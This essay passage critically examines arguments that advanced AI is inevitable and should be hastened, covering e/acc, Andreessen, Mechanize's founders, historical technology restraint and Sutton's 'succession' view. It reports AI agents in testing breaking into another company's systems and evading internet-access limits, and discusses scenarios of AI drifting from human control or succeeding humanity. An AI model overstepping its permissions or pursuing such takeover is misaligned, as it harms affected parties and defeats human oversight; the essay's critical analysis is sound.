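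Jezos and bayeslord have a better argument against central control, which doesn't depend on thermodynamics. They argue that officials work with simple models of a complex society, that information gets lost on its way up to them, and that corruption at the top damages everything below. Markets, by contrast, let many people try many things. They support this with Ronald Fisher's theorem about natural selection. In their version, average fitness rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness, so they want more variance and less regulation.

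This is a fair case against planning an economy in detail. It is less convincing against a narrow rule, such as a limit on one kind of experiment, because such a rule leaves most of the variety in place. Fisher's theorem also works through the failure of the less fit, so, like Kelly's rule of testing technologies by using them, it depends on some surviving the failures.

Jezos and bayeslord acknowledge in a footnote that the idea of capitalism as a form of intelligence goes back to the British philosopher Nick Land. Land and others developed their accelerationism at Warwick University in the 1990s. The newsletter Ecstatic Integration describes it as a nihilist version of Californian Extropianism that called for techno-capital to accelerate beyond the human. Land later turned to illiberal politics. The e/acc founders kept his view that capital has a direction of its own, but added optimism.

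### Andreessen's manifesto

Marc Andreessen, a cofounder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, brought the movement a much larger audience. He put "e/acc" in his Twitter profile and, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen 2023), named Beff Jezos, bayeslord, Land and Kurzweil among his "patron saints". His main argument is economic, and he hardly mentions physics.

Andreessen thinks everything good comes from growth, which has only three sources: more people, more natural resources and better technology. He argues that populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited, so only technology can drive growth for ever. He says markets find the best uses for it. He calls the combination of technology and markets the "techno-capital machine", a phrase he credits to Land, and says it keeps growing as falling prices free people to buy new things. He wants energy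 use per person to rise a thousandfold and thinks the Earth could support fifty billion people or more.

Andreessen defines accelerationism as the "conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development", intended "to ensure the fulfillment of the Law of Accelerating Returns". If Kurzweil's law were a true law, nobody would have to ensure its fulfillment. Andreessen evidently treats it as a trend that people can keep going or allow to lapse. This fits the evidence on computing better than Kurzweil's talk of an "inexorable result", since the trend in computing depended on continued investment. Andreessen ends by quoting the physicist David Deutsch, who says that "the future is open, not predetermined" and that we are all responsible for it.

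Andreessen goes much further against precaution than More, who at least proposed a procedure for deciding when a restriction is justified. Andreessen calls the precautionary principle "deeply immoral", says "we must jettison it with extreme prejudice", and proposes no replacement. He also lists "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "risk management" among the names of a campaign that he says has demoralised society for sixty years. Yet he wants many more nuclear power stations, which could hardly operate without risk management. His strongest argument against caution is that slowing AI causes deaths. Whether it does depends on how much AI would speed up medicine and on what else it might do.

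Andreessen supports his economic case with a finding by the economist William Nordhaus that inventors capture only about two per cent of the value of their inventions, and concludes that innovation is "inherently philanthropic". Nordhaus's figure is evidence that people have gained a great deal from past technology. But it is an average and concerns how the gains are divided, so it doesn't show whether a new technology will do more good than harm, particularly if the harm falls on people who neither make nor buy it.

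The Australian economist John Quiggin (2023) thought Andreessen had missed the best example for his own case, solar power. Andreessen names nuclear fission and fusion as the "silver bullets" for clean energy. Quiggin noted that new nuclear plants have barely kept pace with the closure of old ones, whereas the world was adding around 400 gigawatts of solar panels a year, almost as much as its total nuclear capacity. Solar power grew from almost nothing, and its costs plummeted. Governments supported it generously at first, before markets largely took over. Quiggin's example therefore supports optimism about technology but weakens the claim that progress comes from leaving markets alone.

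### Inevitability, benefit and rivalry

Critics often say that e/acc rests on inevitability. The machine-learning engineer Daniel Bashir told Santiago Cortés that inevitability is "a really key aspect" of this thinking and that its account of progress feels ahistorical. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* attacks a technological imperative "framed as inevitable". Yet it also gives the movement's message as "accelerate or die", which implies that a society could refuse to accelerate and that refusing would be a disaster.

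*The Stories We Govern By*, a 2025 AI ethics conference paper by Oldenburg and Papyshev, looked for determinism more systematically. It compared Andreessen's manifesto with a text from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation, which wants a global "off switch" for superintelligence, and one from DAIR, a research institute focused on AI's present harms. For each text, Oldenburg and Papyshev asked what future the writers want, how they see society, what role they give to science, and how much room they leave for human choice.

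They conclude that Andreessen rejects technological determinism in theory but embraces another form of it. They say he celebrates individual agency but treats free markets as the only path to prosperity and every alternative as doomed. They find something similar in the other two texts, where the writers treat disaster or entrenched injustice as certain unless people follow their recommendations.

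Their reading of Andreessen's attitude is fair, but "determinism" here covers both the claim that only one path leads to an outcome and the claim that the outcome will happen whatever people choose. Andreessen makes the first claim about markets and prosperity. He doesn't make the second, and much of his manifesto complains about people who, in his view, are successfully preventing prosperity. The comparison also uses only one text from each camp, so it doesn't show how common either claim is among accelerationists. Some do rely more heavily on inevitability, such as the founders of the AI company Mechanize in a 2025 essay.

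These texts mostly use inevitability to make opponents look foolish for trying to stop acceleration. The reason they give for joining in is that the result will be good. Andreessen relies on two claims from the argument set out at the start, that the benefits will be very large and that people can make them arrive sooner, and he could drop inevitability altogether. The e/acc founders could not drop it so easily, because they use the "will of the universe" both to predict what is coming and to say what people should want.

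An argument from benefit needs evidence about the benefits and dangers of the particular technology. Andreessen mostly lists past successes, such as the Green Revolution as an answer to starvation and vaccines as an answer to pandemics. These show that technology can solve very large problems, but they are little evidence about the dangers of a new one. Mother Jones objects that tools we already have could make a better world, so we need not wait for new forms of consciousness. Rates of maternal death, for example, differ widely between countries with access to the same medicine. New technology could still help, but the difference suggests that who benefits depends only partly on when it arrives. Verdon, who founded a hardware company, and Andreessen, who invests in dozens of AI firms, also both stand to profit from faster AI, which doesn't make them wrong but is a reason to ask for more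 evidence than they give.

National rivalry is a separate argument for acceleration. It plays almost no part in the founders' texts, and Jezos and bayeslord even liked the idea of an "archipelago of network states", small communities with different rules competing for members and capital. Andreessen gives national rivalry one paragraph, where he says that American technological strength is a force for good and that "technologically weak liberal democracies lose to their autocratic rivals".

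Global leadership became the American government's main argument for acceleration. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a threshold of computing power, 10²⁶ operations, above which regulatory duties applied. The Trump administration's 2025 order, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", declared that the United States must "act decisively to retain global leadership". Oldenburg and Papyshev see the 2025 order as a marked shift towards accelerationist and nationalist language that treats regulation mainly as a hindrance to American supremacy. They do not claim to know how such ideas reach policymakers.

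Oldenburg and Papyshev also say that this way of framing AI reinforces a belief that its progress is inevitable. But the phrase they quote from the order, about acting decisively to keep the lead, suggests that the government thinks it could lose that lead. The government seems to treat it as inevitable only that somebody will build advanced AI, and to see who gets there first as the one open question.

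This makes the argument from rivalry weaker in one way than the argument from benefit. Rivalry supports speed only if the rivals would not slow down too. If both sides slow down equally, the lead stays the same, so someone who cares only about the lead has no objection to an agreed slowdown that the other side can be trusted to keep. Andreessen would still object, because he thinks everyone would lose the benefits.

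## Is a technology that rivals want bound to be built?

Vinge had already argued in 1993 that progress towards superhuman machines would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He thought advances in automation bring such large economic, military or even artistic advantages that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

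He meant every advance, including modest improvements to networks and interfaces by developers who mostly would not realise that their work was leading towards superhuman intelligence. A government that wanted to stop short of the singularity would therefore have to pick one product in a long series of useful and fairly harmless ones, and forbid everything after it.

### Who the "someone else" would be

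If every government forbade a technology, only an outlaw group or a government that cheated could build it. Whether a government would cheat depends on how much it expects to gain and how much it fears the technology.

Suppose that two countries must each decide whether to build a machine. A country that builds it alone gains 10 and its rival loses 10, but if both build it, neither gets ahead. There is also a probability *p* that the machine, whoever builds it, causes a disaster in which each country loses 100. If its rival holds back, a country does better by building only if

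*10 × (1 − p) > 100 × p*

which means that *p* must be below one in eleven. If both countries think the danger is smaller than that, each will build whatever the other does, as Vinge predicted. If both think it is larger, each still wants to build when the other is building, since it then faces the danger anyway, but each prefers to hold back when the other does. An agreement can then last if they trust each other enough. With a danger of ten per cent, a country will keep the agreement only if it puts the chance that its rival is secretly building at one in ten or less. With a danger of twenty per cent, it will keep the agreement even if it puts that chance at six in ten.

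The numbers are invented, but they illustrate a tension in Vinge's position. A government that shared his fear of a superhuman machine would have little reason to want to build it first. His argument is much stronger for the earlier advances, which are profitable and mostly safe. It is also strong if governments disagree about the danger, because a government that puts the risk at two per cent will build the machine, and then the others will want to build it too.

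Mistaken beliefs about a rival can have the same effect. The United States began its atomic bomb project largely because it feared that Germany would build a bomb first. By the end of 1944, American investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near having one, but the work continued, and within a year the United States had dropped two bombs on Japan.

### The case that the future is already written

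Vinge's argument is about incentives. The founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, added an argument from history. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) claims that people will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and way, whatever anyone chooses now. It compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley. Barriers can delay the stream, but it still reaches the bottom.

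Barnett and his colleagues say that the "tech tree" is "discovered, not forged". The term "tech tree" comes from strategy games, in which players must acquire some technologies before they can reach others. They offer two kinds of evidence that the real tree is fixed.

The first is simultaneous invention. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the modern method of smelting aluminium in 1886. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany each ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and his colleagues also estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it two years later.

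The second is convergence between societies that had no contact. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found a civilisation that had developed separately from his own for over 10,000 years. The Aztecs nevertheless had irrigated farms, cities on rectangular grids, the concept of zero, currency, a hereditary nobility and tax officials. The essay infers from this that societies often have only one efficient way to solve a problem.

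Nick Bostrom made a more cautious claim, the technological completion conjecture, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). It holds that if people do not effectively stop scientific and technological development, they will eventually obtain all the important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture specifies no dates or order, and it concerns capabilities, which different machines can often provide equally well. It could be true even if governments delayed a technology for a century and then chose a much safer version of it. Besides claiming that capabilities will arrive, Barnett and his colleagues make claims about their order and form, which need more evidence.

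### What multiple discovery shows

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 cases of simultaneous invention. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions are in place and do not depend on any single inventor. Robert Merton, an American sociologist of science, later found 261 cases. He suggested that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", including those that seem to have had one discoverer, according to *Classics in Historiography of Science*. For example, many of Henry Cavendish's discoveries were unknown when he died, and other scientists made them again.

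Barnett and his colleagues quote Merton in their support, but Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, said that discoveries are "inevitable" only under certain conditions, which nobody had identified well. Historians know who succeeded, but usually not how many others worked on the same problem and failed, so they don't know how many scientists it takes to make a solution likely within a given time. Merton worried about officials who funded only one team per problem to avoid waste. With so few people at work, a discovery might become "anything but inevitable", at least for a while.

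Suppose that each team working on a problem has a ten per cent chance of solving it in a given year. The chance that at least one of *n* teams solves it that year is

*1 − 0.9ⁿ*

which is 65 per cent for ten teams and ten per cent for one. The average wait goes from about a year and a half to ten years. Merton wrote this as a warning to people who wanted science to go faster, but somebody who wanted it to go slower could read it as advice.

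Lists of examples also cannot show how common multiple discovery is, because they leave out discoveries made by only one person or team. The economist Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects studies that estimate the rate. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 per cent said somebody had already beaten them to their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the chance of being beaten over a whole project is about 2.5 per cent. In structural biology, where nearly everybody deposits results in one database, two or more teams had independently worked out 2.9 per cent of protein structures. Patent records are harder to interpret, but Clancy estimates that later inventors reinvent at most about eight per cent of patented inventions over a decade.

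If the chance that somebody else publishes an idea is two or three per cent a year, there is a better than even chance that nobody will do so in twenty years. But two or three per cent is the figure for an idea picked at random, and most ideas are not very important. Scientists can often see which problems matter, and more of them work on those. In the structural biology data, the most popular group of proteins attracted almost fifty times as many submissions as the typical group. If the yearly chance is ten per cent, the probability that nobody makes the discovery in twenty years falls to about 12 per cent. Clancy concludes that the main body of human knowledge does not depend on particular discoverers, but that its smaller details do.

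This probably explains why the engineer and writer Brian Potter reached what looks like the opposite answer. In an essay excerpted in (Roughly) Daily's *Great minds think alike* (2025), he judged that multiple invention was "extremely common". He was considering problems that many people wanted to solve with the same materials, such as steel that rusts and lamps that set off explosions in mines. Advanced AI is clearly a problem of this kind, since governments and companies around the world know how valuable it would be. On this point the evidence favours Mechanize. If one laboratory closed, another would very probably make the same discoveries.

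But like Kurzweil's smooth curves, these lists are poor evidence about what happens when a rule stops most inventors at once, because nearly all the inventors on them were free to keep trying. The lists also can't include inventions that people could have made but never did.

Wars are closer to an experiment, because they cut scientists off from one another. Clancy describes a study of the titles of scientific papers during the First World War, when journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late. Each year, scientists on the two sides worked on less similar topics. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians built up whole fields that Americans had barely touched. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis spent twenty years stuck on a problem before a Soviet colleague showed him a body of work on such problems. These cases are evidence against the claim that separate societies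 develop the same things in the same order, at least for particular fields. They are much weaker evidence about goals that both sides already recognise and badly want.

### How long inventions wait

Barnett and his colleagues say that technologies routinely appear soon after they become possible. Technologies do build on earlier ones, and a writer in Asterisk, who has charted over 1,550 technologies and more than 1,700 links between them, says that inventions always descend from something earlier. But some technologies on his chart appeared long after they became possible. An hourglass needs blown glass, which people in the Middle East were making 2,000 years ago, but the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338. The parts of the maser, the forerunner of the laser, were available for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them, according to another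 piece by Potter, excerpted in (Roughly) Daily.

Luke Drago, who cofounded a company that builds AI to assist individual workers, disputes the example of the Aztecs. He points out in *Technocalvinism* that the peoples of ancient Mexico put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport. Historians often explain this by the lack of animals to pull carts. Drago replies that people can push carts and wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but used them as pack animals instead of hitching them to carts.

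A defender of Mechanize could answer that Mexico eventually got carts from the Spanish, whose technology had helped them conquer it. This is a fair point, and a worrying one for a country considering giving up AI alone. But the defender would then be dropping the claim that isolated societies converge and relying on competition between societies in contact, which was Vinge's argument. The evidence from the Aztecs adds little to that argument.

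Drago also argues that people brought modern AI forward by choice. Google published the design behind today's language models, although keeping it secret might have been more profitable, and donors who expected no return funded OpenAI when it was a non-profit. If he is right that such decisions moved advanced AI closer by decades, its arrival date was never fixed. Slowing a technology is harder than speeding it up, though, because one donor can bring it forward but holding it back needs the agreement of nearly everybody who could build it.

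### The record of restraint

Barnett and his colleagues address the obvious counterexamples in their essay. They say nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, oil, gas and dams can do the same job for nearly the same cost. They think the true test is a technology with no substitute, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite international efforts to stop them. They call human cloning a genuine counterexample, but argue that a country would have to wait decades or even centuries to gain a serious advantage from it, and that only about one generation has passed since it became feasible. They conclude, more narrowly than they began, that people can delay or regulate a technology that offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages, but that efforts to prevent it altogether will fail.

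Other writers have found more restraint in the historical record. Katja Grace of AI Impacts listed examples in the essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), including recombinant DNA, human cloning and vaccines. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas argued in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that restraint has been more common than people think. Such cases are easy to overlook because a weapon that nobody built leaves few traces for historians.

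The outcomes differ a good deal, and it helps to ask in each case whether people prevented the technology, delayed it or changed its form.

| Technology | What people did | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Most countries agreed from 1968 not to acquire them | Limited their spread to nine states |
| Biological weapons | Governments banned them by treaty in 1972, and the Soviet Union secretly kept its programme | Ended the declared programmes, but did not prevent cheating |
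| Recombinant DNA (splicing genes from one organism into another) | Biologists paused some experiments in 1974 and resumed most of them under safety rules from 1975 | A short delay, then a change of form |
| Human cloning | Many countries banned it after the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1996 | Prevention so far |
| Strong encryption | The United States restricted exports until 2000 | A change of form for some years |
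| Strep A vaccines | American regulators barred trials in people from the 1970s to the 2000s | A delay of about 25 years |

Nuclear weapons are Mechanize's main example, but they support a weaker claim. Rivalry did produce the first bombs, and the Soviet Union had one four years after the United States. After that, the prediction is much less accurate. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but only nine have it today. Sweden gave up a programme, and South Africa dismantled six finished bombs. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to about 12,000. Some countries could do without a bomb because an ally promised to defend them with its own. Still, many governments that could have built this uniquely powerful weapon chose not to.

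None of this would reassure somebody who thinks the first superintelligent machine is the dangerous one, because limiting the spread of a weapon is much easier than stopping the first country that wants it from building it. Limiting the spread matters more if the danger grows with the number of builders.

Export controls failed to stop the spread of encryption for a reason that may not apply to AI. A program is easy to copy, and one person with an internet connection could send it abroad. The controls did lead American companies to sell deliberately weakened software overseas during the 1990s. Some websites still accepted the weakened keys in 2015, when researchers found that attackers could exploit them. Training the most capable AI systems takes very large numbers of specialised chips, which are much harder to hide than a program. But the finished model is a file, and once somebody has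 stolen or published it, controlling it looks more like controlling encryption.

Recombinant DNA is the closest of these cases to a pause on AI research, since the researchers proposed the pause themselves and knew that rivals could overtake them. They held back for only a few months before agreeing on rules, which included using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. The field then grew quickly. The pause and the rules worked partly because the same community of scientists proposed them and did the research, and because the safe methods were good enough for most purposes.

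The restraint on human cloning has lasted longest without anyone breaking it, as far as we know. Barnett and his colleagues may well be right that the advantage would have come too slowly to tempt anyone. But a delay of one generation would give people who want time to make AI safe most of what they are asking for. The essay treats such a delay as almost nothing because it considers only whether the technology arrives.

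### Can anything count against the thesis?

Drago's most serious charge is that Barnett and his colleagues have made their position impossible to falsify. He notes that they first made their claim about all technologies, then retreated to those that offer an overwhelming advantage. On his account, they judge how useful a technology is by whether anybody built it, so they can dismiss any technology that people held back as lacking a decisive advantage.

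A defender can answer that we can judge the advantage beforehand. In 1945 anyone could see that one plane with an atomic bomb could do as much damage as hundreds without one, without waiting to see which countries would build it. The defender could then predict that countries able to build such weapons will do so, but would have to admit that many did not. Defenders can reasonably argue that alliances served as a substitute, but only if they say in advance what counts as one. Otherwise they could find a substitute in almost any case of restraint.

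A claim that people will eventually build something can also never be proved wrong unless it comes with a deadline, and Barnett and his colleagues do not give one. They could predict, for example, that once AI systems able to do most jobs become feasible, no agreement among the leading powers will hold them back for more than ten years. That would be a bold and useful prediction, and a treaty could prove it wrong.

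More specifically, they argue that in the long run AI that replaces workers will outcompete AI that assists them. Someone with a better vacuum cleaner can still clean only one room at a time, whereas a company with a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms without any cleaners. Drago replies that tools for workers could keep improving as more people buy them, as solar panels did with the help of subsidies. He admits that such tools might not stay competitive at every task forever, and that his plan requires people to act before automation takes hold. The argument that workers become a bottleneck seems right, but it only shows what companies will want if the law leaves them free to choose. Societies have often forbidden profitable arrangements, though a country that did this alone would put itself at a disadvantage.

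Even some people who share most of Mechanize's outlook reject this conclusion. *Water Above the Ocean*, written by a self-described technodeterminist, accepts that modes of production strongly shape societies. But it points out that water also sits in mountain lakes, and that some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years. Its best example is the end of the British Empire. In its view, Britain was always going to lose its colonies, but Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while in India millions of people had to leave their homes and hundreds of thousands died. If two routes to the same end can differ that much, most of what people care about is still undecided even when the end is fixed.

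### The pauses of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, two leading AI companies paused some of their work while their rivals were free to continue. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

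In September an OpenAI agent got round the limits on its internet access. The Associated Press reported that the company said it would pause all other training and tool use for its most capable models, and resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do.

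These events count against the cruder versions of the inevitability claim, on which competition always keeps a company from stopping. OpenAI did stop, with no law forcing it to. But its own systems had failed, and an agent that breaks into other firms is bad for business, so commercial interest and caution both favored stopping. A pause is harder when a system works well and is dangerous only in the long run.

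The pauses were also short and one-sided. Within days of OpenAI's second pause, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September. Anthropic had already dropped its promise to stop developing AI without adequate safeguards in February, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported. These events are a strong example of the pressure Vinge described.

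The pauses so far are evidence that companies can delay particular systems by weeks or months. Barnett and his colleagues allow for delay, as do their critics, so the pauses do not show which side is right. A better test would be an agreed pause that bound all the leading companies and lasted long enough for one of them to gain a great deal by cheating.

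## If it is bound to come, does it follow that we should hasten it?

Barnett and colleagues, who founded Mechanize, predict that people will build machines that can do every job, whatever anyone decides now, and that no agreement to hold back AI would last. They think the only real choice is whether to hasten the change or wait for others to start it, and they chose to hasten it. Their forecast may be wrong, but even a perfect forecast would not be enough to justify that choice.

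### Can anyone move the date?

If the date of arrival is fixed, nobody can hasten the technology, and an engineer who joins Mechanize to speed up automation is wasting his time. If the date can move, people may be able to delay the technology as well as hasten it. An accelerationist who thinks that haste works and restraint is futile has to explain why people can bring the date forward but not push it back.

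Barnett and his colleagues don't claim that if a technology is bound to come, we should hasten it, since they allow that people may be able to delay even a very valuable one. So on their account, a government, at least, could try to delay the technology instead of hastening it or waiting for it.

The most plausible reason to think the date can be moved earlier but not later is that one company can hasten a technology, while holding it back takes nearly all of them. This difference matters less than it seems to for people already doing the work. Suppose that a technology needs 100 units of work and that twenty teams each do one unit a year, so it arrives in five years. A twenty-first team would bring the date forward by about three months, and if one of the twenty stopped, the date would slip by about as much. Rivals might expand to fill the gap, but in that case they would probably have done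 much of the newcomer's work too. The difference matters more for larger changes, because twenty more teams could halve the wait without anyone else's agreement, but stopping the work altogether would require all twenty existing teams to agree. This is a good reason to doubt that a permanent ban is achievable, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a delay is.

The word "inevitable" also leaves out the time scale. As Borretti (2026) points out in *On Inevitability*, it covers the entire future, over which almost anything will happen, including human extinction. He suggests the term "n-inevitable", where *n* is a number of years. To call superintelligence 10-inevitable is to say that it will arrive within ten years whatever people do. That claim could turn out to be false, and Borretti thinks it is. But even if it were true, it would fix only the latest date. People could still choose whether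 superintelligence arrived in the third year or the tenth, and seven more years might be long enough to solve some of the problems.

### What is fixed, and what that leaves open

The table shows what people can still choose when a technology's arrival, its date or its form is fixed. A fixed date implies that the technology will come, so the table never treats the date as fixed without also treating the arrival as fixed.

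| What is fixed | What people can still choose | What they can usefully try |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Whether, when and in what form | Speed, delay, steering or giving it up for good |
| Whether | When and in what form | Speed, delay or steering |
| Whether and form | When | Speed or delay |
| Whether and when | Form | Steering |
| Form | Whether and when | Speed, delay or giving it up, but not a safer version |
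| Whether, when and form | Nothing about the technology | Preparing for it |

Whenever people can usefully hasten a singularity, they can also usefully delay it, though it may be difficult to get enough of them to agree.

Mechanize's position is closest to the third row, since its founders expect roughly the same technologies to arrive in roughly the same way and allow only for delay. This seems to help the case for speed, because hurrying would not make the technology worse if it will take the same form whenever it comes. But the outcome for people can still vary, because the same technology can arrive in a country that has prepared for it or in one that hasn't.

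Barnett seems to accept this. *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* quotes a 2023 comment in which Barnett described how AI might go wrong. AI systems gradually take over the work, people hand them control, and the systems' values drift until they stop listening to humans, who end up disempowered or extinct. Barnett thought people might be able to use AI to foresee this and take steps against it. He told Kulveit that he still largely agreed with the comment, though he had worded it poorly. Someone else in the discussion compared the choice to stopping a car going 60 miles an hour. Even if the car is bound to stop, the passengers care whether the driver brakes slowly or hits a wall.

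### From "will" to "should"

David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that writers on morality move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be, without explaining how the second follow from the first. Likewise, the fact that something will happen does not show that it ought to happen. Borretti gives the example of a man who reasons that since he will die someday, he might as well die today.

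The argument for haste set out at the start fills this gap with four premises:

1. The outcome will be good.
2. It is better to have it earlier than later.
3. The person who receives the advice can bring the date forward.
4. Hurrying will not make the outcome worse, or not by enough to cancel the gain.

Given these four premises, the argument is valid if people should do what makes things better, at least when it requires little sacrifice. It fails if any of the four is missing. Death is certain, and most people could hasten their own, but they don't think it good. A solar eclipse is certain and beautiful, but seeing one in May is no better than seeing one in June. A child may be right that summer is good and that having it sooner would be better, but cannot make it come sooner. A trainee surgeon will one day operate alone, patients would gain from having another surgeon sooner, and the hospital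 could let her start tomorrow, but it should still wait until she has finished her training.

The four premises don't include the claim that the technology is inevitable. Anyone who accepts them has a reason to hasten it even if it might never come, and that possibility makes the reason stronger. Suppose the technology would bring the same benefit every year for a century. An engineer whose work decides whether people ever get it adds a hundred years of benefit, while one who only brings forward an inevitable technology by a year adds one. Inevitability likewise reduces what opponents can achieve, since they can at most postpone the harm.

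Inevitability does have one effect on what people should do. Nobody has a duty to do the impossible, so if nobody can prevent a technology, nobody has a duty to prevent it. The remaining choice is whether it comes sooner or later. Someone who would most like it never to come, and would otherwise like it to come late, should now aim to delay it, while someone who already wanted it soon still does.

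Believing that the technology is inevitable is a reason to switch to favoring haste only for people who would prefer never to have it but think that, if it must come, it had better come soon. This view is coherent, and some people hold it because they fear that a worse government will develop the technology first or because they expect a delay to make the eventual change more sudden. But inevitability doesn't establish either claim, so each needs its own evidence.

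### The last section of the Mechanize essay

Barnett and his colleagues seem to know that inevitability alone does not justify hastening full automation. They begin the last section of their essay, "Full automation is desirable", by admitting that a reader might accept everything so far and still want to delay full automation, to keep human labour relevant for as long as possible. They answer that the benefits of automating all jobs will probably far exceed the costs, which makes it desirable to accelerate the inevitable rather than delay it.

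The benefits the founders list include material abundance, medical cures that could greatly extend the lives of billions of people alive now, an end to chronic pain, and a greater capacity for joy. These benefits support the first premise and part of the second, because a cure can't help someone who dies before it arrives. What the founders wrote about jet engines and the Aztecs makes their recommendation neither stronger nor weaker.

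The essay leaves out the fourth premise. The only motive for delay it discusses is the wish to protect human labour, so it doesn't address the wish for more time to make the machines safe. Barnett addressed that in the discussion that Kulveit started. He thinks that AIs are unlikely to take power by force and that a pause would not meaningfully reduce the risk. Even if it did, he thinks the risk is low enough to accept for the sake of the billions of lives that faster AI could save.

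This argument for speed is complete, and it does not mention inevitability. Its weakness is that it depends on how likely a violent takeover is and how much a pause would reduce that likelihood, and Barnett gives no number for either.

Others in the discussion questioned whether the outcome would be good even without violence. Barnett thinks it would be wrong for AIs to seize power by force, but probably good or at least neutral for people to willingly transfer power to them through legal and economic processes. One person asked what would happen if AIs lawfully bought up farmland until large numbers of people could no longer provide for themselves. Barnett agreed that it would be bad if many people died destitute, but he expected so much abundance that it would be easy to look after everyone. He thought people could live on welfare, charity, help from relatives, investments, or jobs in which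 customers prefer a human.

Abundance would make support cheap, but welfare and charity depend on somebody's willingness to pay, and the person who raised the farmland case doubted that people would still have the economic leverage to get their share. Barnett may be right that governments would provide support, but his confidence rests on a prediction about politics, which is harder to make than one about technology.

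Another participant noticed that the founders spend most of the essay on inevitability and very little on whether the result is good, and took this as a sign that they were justifying themselves. Someone replied that the relative length of the two parts is almost no evidence of their real views, which seems right. The imbalance is still a problem for readers, because the conclusion depends on the result being good, and the founders give no figures or evidence for that.

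### Sutton on succession

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the 2024 Turing Award, draws a similar conclusion about a much larger change. He helped to create reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn rewards. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that "succession" is inevitable, by which he means that AI, or people enhanced by AI, will take over from humanity as it is now. His argument has four steps:

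1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view that could settle how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent agents around will gain resources and power.

Patel accepted all four steps, but their conclusion covers a wide range of futures, from machines wiping people out to people becoming cleverer with the help of machines. Sutton acknowledged that the possibilities include both good and bad outcomes.

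Sutton has drawn advice from the forecast several times. In September 2025 he told a conference in Shanghai that people should embrace AI "with courage, pride and a sense of adventure", according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). In the abstract of a February 2026 talk, *The future of AI* (2026), he said that AI can be seen as a major stage the universe was bound to reach, "in which case it should be embraced". That conclusion needs another premise, since a stage that was bound to come can still be a bad one.

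Sutton gave Patel independent reasons for welcoming succession. People have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and building an intelligent machine would be a success in that effort. This is a good reason to value the knowledge, but people could have it without handing over power. He also sees AI as the latest of four great stages of the universe, after dust and stars, planets, and life. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas people design AIs and can change them deliberately. But a stage can be new and important without being better than the one before, much as the e/acc founders' "will of the universe" could favour a future that nobody would want.

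Sutton's most practical reason was that the world is "pretty bad" now, so he is open to change. Patel replied that a Russian in the 1900s might have agreed that the tsar was governing badly but still wanted to know what the change would be before supporting it. When Sutton suggested that people might think of AIs as their offspring, Patel pointed out that Nazis were human too, and that we would worry about handing power to a future generation of them.

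Sutton answered that most people have never had much influence over who controls states or atomic bombs. He thought they should concentrate on their own lives and not feel entitled to decide the future. That is reasonable advice for most of us, but it is less suitable for the few hundred people who design the most powerful AI systems. They have unusual influence, and building a successor to humanity is at odds with the modesty he recommends.

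In June 2025 Sutton had told an audience in Singapore that the outcome would be an "unalloyed good", according to NUS's *Experience beats knowledge* (2025). That is hard to reconcile with what he told Patel about bad outcomes. But he does not argue for haste. He expected superintelligent agents to take several decades, and he told Patel that any change should be voluntary. He opposes centralised control of AI because he thinks authorities would abuse the power and that good things come from cooperation. If change should be voluntary, though, people who don't want succession have some claim to refuse it, and it is difficult to see how billions of them could refuse without a government acting for them.

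Sutton made a more cautious argument for acceptance at a conference in Toronto in 2023. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he warned against keeping AI agents in an inferior position, since they might eventually assert their place as our successors. If he is right, people would be wise to treat powerful AIs well once they exist, but the warning could also be a reason not to build them yet.

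Kulveit suspects that views like Sutton's will spread for reasons unrelated to their truth. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, he argues that thinking about AI's risks is painful, and that ideologies that present the replacement of humanity as desirable, heroic or inevitable relieve that pain. This may explain some of their appeal, but it doesn't show that they are wrong, since a comforting belief can be true.

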